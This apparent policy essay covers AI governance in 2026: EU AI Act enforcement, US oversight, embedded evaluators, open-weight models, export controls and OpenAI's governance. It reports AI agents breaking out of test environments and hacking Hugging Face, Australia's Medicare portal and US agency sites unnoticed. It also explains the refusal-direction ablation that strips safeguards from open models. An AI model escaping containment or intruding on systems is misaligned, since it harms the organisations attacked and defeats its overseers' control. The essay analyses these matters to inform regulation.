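The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, asking about security, external testing and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific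 Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss models that had escaped human control. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU.

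### The research exemption

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these tests. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research analyses in a memorandum, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Lawmakers wrote in the Act's preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, that they wanted to avoid undermining research. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On this reading, the AI Office has no authority over an agent that breaks out during a pre-release test, even if it harms Hugging Face, though laws against hacking would still apply.

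The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Article 55 gives this view some support because it lists development as a source of risk that providers must address. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the breakouts could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

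The exemption ends once a model is on sale, so it does not cover the testing that companies continue to do after that. Sol was OpenAI's flagship in July, so this could matter a great deal in its case if European customers could already use the version under test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A company may also lose the exemption by using a model for its own work. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, though it finds the position of general-purpose models uncertain. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that a model can fall under the Act without a public release.

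The exemption does not extend to tests "in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape involving Hugging Face hardly fits that description.

The Commission's case looks good for models already on sale but much weaker for a model that a company neither sells nor uses. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product goes on the market. The law is therefore weakest for models a company does not release, which may be its most capable ones.

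OpenAI may also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for the July attack on Hugging Face, because the power to fine began on 2 August. The Commission might find it easier to pursue OpenAI for failing to report the May incident, if a court accepts that the failure continued into August.

### Forty people and thirty companies

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe. That is little more than one person for each company that received the first requests, although only some of those companies make frontier models. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

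The AI Office seems to be like Aghion and Tirole's overstretched principal, with formal authority over more companies than it can investigate. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal technical talks with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks fall short. The talks take fewer resources and may well produce franker answers, but the companies decide much of what the office hears. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access to Mythos 5 through negotiation.

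The Commission can hire outside experts, but few people are qualified to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them already work with the developers. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contract with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, for example, has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The rule does not automatically exclude METR's staff, but the Commission may have the most difficulty appointing the people who know these models best.

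Even a successful evaluation may come too late to matter. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Developers replace their models every few months, while a case with preliminary findings, replies and an appeal can take years.

### How far the Brussels effect reaches

The EU has often changed what companies do outside its borders without having authority there. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" and set out the argument in a 2020 book of that title. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules, and selling one product worldwide is often cheaper than selling two versions. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers worldwide. Companies that have paid to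 comply may then lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on competitors.

Bradford gives five conditions for this. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be strict. The people or things it regulates must be unable to move away easily, and treating each market separately must be costly for companies.

The AI Act meets some of these conditions well. The EU has about 450 million consumers, who will not move abroad to get access to better AI. Developers cannot avoid the Act by moving their servers, because it applies to models sold in the EU wherever they are hosted. The Act's obvious weakness is enforcement capacity.

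A developer trains a model once, so if European law leads it to run another safety test or remove a dangerous ability, customers in Brazil benefit too. But a developer can release a model in some markets and not others. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June, but a company can sort users roughly by location much more easily, using internet and billing addresses. Meta withheld a new Llama model from Europe in 2024, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. If the Commission asked a developer to withdraw a model, the model could therefore remain available everywhere else.

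In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that states keep formidable powers over markets and firms, but a few companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. Through the Brussels effect, the EU's power over its market can influence those decisions. That influence is strongest where a company needs European sales and weakest before there is a product to sell. It also does little to inform other governments, because the findings of a European evaluation would largely be confidential. A ministry in Nairobi, for example, would have no right to read them.

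### What American officials can see

Most of the leading developers are within reach of US courts, but no federal law gives officials a general right to inspect a frontier model. Under the voluntary scheme in President Trump's June executive order, officials see a model only in the last 30 days before release, when it is nearly finished. The scheme gives them no right to see how the company trained the model or which models it decided to keep.

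Officials have some powers to compel answers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents and testimony, and CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. A subpoena obtains what a company has written down, but if the company has misjudged its own model, those records are less useful than testing the model.

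On 29 September about 20 technology executives and investors had lunch at the White House and, with Trump, signed a commitment they called "morally binding". According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical account of the event, the document encourages each company to adopt internal controls during training, name a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an external auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained was the company's own board. No public authority receives the reports. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not specify any.

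The audits could still be useful. According to a New York Times report that Görgen cites, OpenAI employees had warned managers months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. A board with its own auditor might have heard about this sooner. But the audit results go to the company, and the government learns only what the company passes on. Trump also suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do.

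OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. One of its tasks would be to define how companies report incidents. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. A private standards body could usefully fill the gap, or it could give the companies a reason to say that legislation is unnecessary.

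### Outside assessors and their terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would get access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

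OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope it agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These terms have advantages. A company has good reasons to hide some details, such as a working jailbreak or a training method that competitors would copy, and it would soon show very little to an assessor who could publish everything. METR's staff can also talk to engineers and notice problems that nobody thought to ask about, which an official in Brussels with a list of questions can't easily do.

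METR and the assessors at OpenAI have less authority and independence than bank examiners. A bank examiner works for a public authority and has a legal right to the bank's records, and the bank cannot end the examination if it dislikes the findings. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, and neither it nor the assessors at OpenAI can order a company to change anything. They may also hesitate to publish something that would lose them their access next time. There is no evidence that any of them has held back for this reason, but a government relying on their reports would find it hard to tell.

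Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, relies on developers' consent to test their models. It has more than 100 technical staff, and developers have let it test many models before release. It has more evaluators than the EU's AI Office has safety staff, but no statutory right to see a model. It lost access to Fable 5 in June when the US government issued its export order. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, later reported that Anthropic had skipped the institute's pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1.

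### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to give the United States its own statutory regime. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Form in early December 2026 | What distinguishes it |
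|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised proposal by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal by Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

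None of the bills was law on 4 December. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but to enact a bill they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each.

The MONITOR Act's approval rule would change companies' incentives most. Under the European law, a model can go on sale unless the Commission finds a reason to intervene, so a company may benefit from the Commission's ignorance. If models needed approval before sale, the regulator's ignorance would hurt the company, which would then have a reason to supply whatever the regulator needs. The company would be in much the same position as the agent in Aghion and Tirole's model, who must convince an uninformed principal that a project is worth approving. But the company would still choose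 what to show the regulator, and a regulator with too few staff would either delay good models or approve them on trust.

The SAFE AI Act would address that problem by placing government officials where METR's staff are now and giving them a legal right to stay. The officials would have the close access that Anthropic grants voluntarily, along with the kind of authority the Commission has on paper. However, most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and the government would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as everyone else.

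### What governments can learn without the companies

A government can learn some things without the developer's help. Its staff can buy an account and test the public version of a model. The AI Office has a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on their models. The warnings from OpenAI's employees show that employees sometimes know about a danger well before the public does.

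Victims and independent researchers are another source. Görgen recounts that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, without OpenAI noticing. Researchers at Transluce discovered this from outside the company. A reporting duty would not have helped, because OpenAI could not report what it had not noticed. OpenAI has since made Transluce one of its embedded assessors, which lets the researchers see much more but also lets OpenAI ask them to delay publication.

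In other cases, only the company knew about an incident at first. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and days later left the case off a published list of incidents. Australia had the right to investigate the attack but did not know about it for more than two months.

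## Open-weight models after release

When the US government wanted to stop Claude Fable 5, it had to write only to Anthropic. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, people in many countries would already have had copies, and neither the company nor the government could have withdrawn them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese AI, reports that few developers of open-weight models also publish their training data and code.

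### What publication changes

| Ability | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The developer and its partners | Anyone with a copy and enough compute |
| Change | The developer, and customers within its limits | Anyone with a copy, with no technical limits |
| Stop | The developer, its data centres, or a government with power over them | Each operator can stop its own copy, but nobody can stop them all |
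| Inspect | The developer and the people it lets in | Anyone can study the weights, but nobody can see how others use them |

The largest open models need expensive machines. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). If an operator compresses each weight to half a byte, a common practice, the model takes up

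2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

of memory. No ordinary home computer has that much, but a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips does. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, and cloud companies rent them out by the hour. A ministry, a university or a well-funded criminal group can therefore run Kimi K3, while most individuals would use it through a hosting company. Moonshot itself did not have enough compute. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling the model. Publishing the weights let other companies serve those customers on their own machines.

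Changing a model can be much cheaper than building one, especially if the aim is to remove its safeguards. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues recorded the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads a request. They averaged these lists for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, r, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every list x:

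x′ = x − (x · r)r

This edit largely stopped 13 open models from refusing harmful requests and did little damage to their other abilities. Anyone can make it permanent by changing the weights. The largest of the 13 models had 72 billion weights, so the result is weaker evidence about a model the size of Kimi K3. However, further training can also remove refusals.

A developer has a better chance of limiting a model if it never teaches the model the dangerous skill. Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights of its newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Some evidence suggests that this approach lasts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports that a model whose training data had been filtered to remove text about biological threats resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such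 text, but could still use dangerous information that a user put in the request. Moonshot's precaution also has a more basic limit, because someone who wants the missing skills can start from the older Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as a further-trained version of K3.

The developer also can no longer repair the model for everyone. Anthropic's new classifier protected every customer of Fable 5 at once, but a fix from Moonshot reaches only the operators who choose to install it.

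When a developer releases a model's weights, the only ability regulators gain is inspection. The EU's AI Office can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it for as long as it likes without asking Moonshot or revealing its test questions. But regulators cannot tell from the weights what data the developer used. Anthropic and OpenAI can watch for hackers on their own services, but no company can do this for people running private copies.

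### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models trail closed ones. He takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale, and finds the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and scored 323.

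Other measures give longer gaps, particularly for hacking. The table adds two findings from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one by Britain's AI Security Institute that Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Measure | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
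| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | The best at each time | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 6–7 months |
| AI Security Institute's hacking analysis, August 2026 | The best available | 4–7 months |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, put the gap at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for tests they have seen, which may explain the difference. However, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Closed models pulled further ahead in November. Raschka adds that companies may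 have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger overall than Fable 5, the model that the US government had shut down. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5 went on sale. Even if the June order had stayed in force, anyone could have downloaded a model with a higher overall score from that date, though perhaps not one as good at hacking.

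### Licences, hosts and businesses

A government has the most power over an open-weight model before release, when it can still order the developer to test it, change it or keep it private. Afterwards it has to deal with whoever hosts or uses the copies.

Licences have done little to restrain determined users. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites including GitHub, where programmers share code, but the files kept circulating. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibit military use. Meta called this unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it. Developers also may or may not own copyright in weights, since American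 copyright protects human authorship and a computer calculates the weights.

A licence works better against a large business, which is easy to find, has assets that make it worth suing, and has a reputation to protect. In its licence for Kimi K2, an earlier model, Moonshot asked companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

Governments can also order Hugging Face, an American company, to take a model down. That would make the model harder to find, but copies would remain on Chinese sites and private drives.

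European law covers the original developer of an open model better than the people who modify it. The AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not from the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies another's model generally counts as the provider of the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so someone who makes a model more dangerous this way will usually have none of a provider's duties, though ordinary criminal law still applies.

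### Attempts to ban Chinese models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025. On 30 January Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea suspended new downloads of the company's app for about two months, and Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government systems.

These measures mainly targeted DeepSeek's own service, which sends users' data to China, and did not remove the weights. Microsoft had begun offering R1 on its own cloud the day before the Italian order. That May, its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that Microsoft did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app, yet the company continued to sell access to the model. Another American company, Perplexity, retrained R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, then published the retrained model. Neither company needed DeepSeek's help,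 and the model's licence allowed both uses.

Kimi K3 led parts of the Trump administration to consider a broader ban on Chinese AI models in July 2026. Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that such a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded. The options included procurement restrictions, security warnings and putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, according to ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios. The ChinaTechNews article says a listing would effectively block American access to the laboratories' technology. That seems too strong, because the Entity List restricts what people send to a listed company, and an American who downloads a model sends the company nothing.

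The Commerce Department has a more suitable power over technology from foreign adversaries, and used it in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian antivirus program Kaspersky. That ban was effective because it also cut off updates from the maker, without which antivirus software soon becomes useless, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without updates.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not listed any Chinese developer for copying American models, and describes procurement bans and support for American open models instead. American companies were increasingly using Chinese models because they cost less, according to an Axios report cited in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Xinhua, citing Hugging Face, reports that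 Chinese models accounted for 41% of the site's downloads over the past year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model many times, or download it once and serve millions of people.

A full ban would still change what banks, hospitals and cloud companies do, because they have lawyers and fear penalties. It would have much less effect on criminals and foreign armies, the users who worry governments most.

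### American export rules on published weights

American export regulations generally do not cover software that its owner has published for anyone to obtain and pass on. In June the government required a licence for one Canadian employee of Anthropic to use Fable 5. If Anthropic had already published the model's weights, the regulations would probably not have applied to them, even though anyone, including the Russian and Chinese armies, could have obtained them.

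The Biden administration kept this exception when it put model weights on the control list in January 2025. Its rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only if the developer kept the weights private. According to Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), the Commerce Department reasoned that sending advanced models abroad, even to allies, raised the risk of countries such as China obtaining them. That reasoning applies even more strongly to weights that anyone can download, but the department left them out because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

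China's commerce ministry said the rule would harm companies worldwide, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) proposed its own export controls. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry took comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there.

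A Chinese ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for new open-source releases of restricted AI technology, with approval more or less on filing. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could also get an automatic licence. Letting foreigners use the model through an app or programming interface would not count. By contrast, the American order of June treated use of a hosted model as an export, while American rules do not restrict published weights. The Chinese approach more closely reflects who controls the model, because a foreigner who has only an app loses the use of it if the company cuts off access.

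Some technologies would be prohibited entirely, including AI that writes and mutates malicious code, according to the spokesperson, and the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A developer presumably could not avoid a prohibition by publishing such a model, but it may be hard to decide which models are covered, because any model that programs well can write some malicious code.

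The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. The draft supports this reading, because a government that issues licences automatically can later decide to examine them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Open releases have continued so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the registration rule was in force. Even the strictest final list would affect only later models, since Beijing cannot recall the copies of this one.

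### The precedent of encryption software

The United States has tried before to stop the spread of software that anyone could copy. In the early 1990s its regulations classed strong encryption programs as munitions, so companies needed a licence to export them. The government argued that foreigners who used them could hide their messages from American intelligence. It readily approved mass-market programs only if they were weak, typically with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one of these keys in eight days using spare computers.

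The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a much stronger program, PGP, in 1991. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Printed books were exempt from the export controls, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program legally.

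Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student, sued the government in 1995. A federal court in San Francisco held that source code is speech and that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government loosened the rules to let people publish encryption source code online if they told the government where to find it. Three months later, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, without deciding whether the controls violated it.

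The government never suffered a final defeat in court. It gave way while facing that risk and complaints from American software companies that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who could offer the same protection.

Bernstein's case would give AI developers only limited help as a precedent. The judges stressed that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and they left open whether the same protection covers code that only machines can read. Model weights, which can number in the trillions, look more like machine-only code than source code.

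In practice, the comparison with PGP fails mainly because of hardware. Anyone with a home computer could run a copy of PGP from a friend. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a powerful server, and American companies design most of the chips in such machines. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued new rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rules restrict sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and require licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

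After a developer publishes a model, chip controls still limit how much AI a country can run, but they don't target particular models and do little to stop someone from using a single rented server. They are also less useful against smaller models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

AI models also fall behind newer ones within months, whereas a good encryption program from the 1990s can still protect a message. A government that controls the next model release therefore keeps some influence over people who already have the last one.

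### Independence or no means of recall

Supporters of open models say they let countries stop depending on foreign companies and governments. Xinhua describes them as affordable tools for less developed nations and criticises an "oligopoly" of closed American developers. Xinhua belongs to the Chinese state, which gains influence when other countries build on Chinese models, but its point is sound. A ministry in Nairobi that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own server would keep the model even if Washington or Beijing ordered a shutdown.

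The ministry would still depend on foreign chips, and on Chinese or American developers for the next version. Its model might also have behaviors from training that nobody in Nairobi chose. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws more often when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet, though CrowdStrike did not claim that this was deliberate. The ministry could at least test for such faults and try to train them out, which it could not do with a closed model's weights.

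Critics object that nobody can correct a mistake after release. Krywko reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models and would lose business in such a world, but the danger is real. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. If criminals start doing this, the developer, Z.ai, can withdraw its own service and publish a safer model, but it cannot disable the copies they already have.

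Closed models usually reach such abilities first, which gives software makers some time to prepare. On the hacking measures, open models match closed ones roughly four to seven months later. That may be long enough to fix a browser that updates itself, but many hospitals and factories run equipment that nobody has updated for years.

The case for openness is strongest for models whose most dangerous abilities are already common, because a recall would achieve little. It is much weaker for the first model that could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon. To prevent the release of such a model, a government has to know about the ability while the weights are still private, and at that stage it depends largely on the developer for this information.

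## Who governs the firms: OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

Governments rely on frontier developers to warn them of dangers, give them access for testing and switch off models when necessary, so it matters who makes those decisions inside the company. At most companies, shareholders elect a board, which hires and fires the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed this arrangement to stop investors from forcing them to put profit first. OpenAI's version failed in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later.

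### What OpenAI's board could do in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take money from investors and pay them a limited profit, capped at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees had a share of the profits but no votes, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft had promised about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

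Few company boards have had as much freedom on paper as OpenAI's. The directors chose their own successors, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive or another director. Their legal duty was to the charity's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The board could also decide when OpenAI had built AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover anything from that point on.

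OpenAI's board had six directors in November 2023, so any four made a majority. Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not.

### Four days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no examples. Microsoft found out just before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

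Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale, which would have made many employees rich, was now in doubt. Murati also wanted Altman back. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft.

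On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft had promised jobs to all the employees. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

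Nobody had the legal power to overrule the board. It gave way because it controlled very little of what OpenAI needed to operate. The staff could leave, and the models ran in Microsoft's data centres. According to press reports at the time, Microsoft had provided only a fraction of the $13 billion, much of it as credit for cloud computing. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, and Nadella said his company could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared.

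The board could have let the company collapse rather than give in. Toner reportedly told executives that this might even be consistent with the mission. But the work would then have continued at Microsoft, where no charity would have controlled it.

### Was it a failure of judgement?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm attributed it to a breakdown in trust (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the old board had acted within its discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company, but it had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

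This supports the view that the directors had enough power and used it badly. They had evidence they could have shared. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its launch, or disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. The staff heard none of this during the crisis, and even Shear reportedly threatened to quit unless the board gave him its reasons in writing. If the directors had shown senior managers their evidence, called Microsoft in advance and lined up a successor the staff respected, they might have kept enough people to run the company.

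The directors might have lost even with a better explanation, which would not have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs or made employees care less about the share sale. Toner has said that the directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop it. They seem to have known that their position was weak. Their legal power would probably have been enough to remove a chief executive whom the staff were willing to lose, but the staff wanted to keep Altman.

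Fortune (2026) compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board could not easily be removed by its owner, Unilever. After a dispute involving that board, seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. A critic quoted in the article calls the arrangement "ill-considered" because the board could do whatever it liked, however much it cost Unilever. OpenAI had nearly the opposite problem, because its board was legally hard to remove but lasted four days.

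### The 2025 restructuring and the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the charity give up control of the business in exchange for shares. To go ahead, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because state attorneys general oversee charities and can sue to protect charitable assets. Delaware's had a say because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California's because OpenAI has its headquarters and assets there. After talks with both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control.

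OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation. It received about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. The Foundation appoints and can remove all of the company's directors, whatever the size of its stake, while Microsoft can't appoint any.

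Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California agreed not to oppose the plan, on several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and must leave shareholders' profits out of it.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can order precautions, including halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend the company's board meetings but not sit on its board.
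- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, must not be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The AI bills in Congress would give a federal regulator the power to halt a release. At OpenAI, a committee of its charity, the Foundation, holds that power, so the two states still depend on the Foundation to use it. The overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's makes this less reassuring. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they would have to overrule themselves. The condition about separate directors changes this very little.

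Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether he was right. The attorneys general can still go to court if the Foundation neglects its mission.

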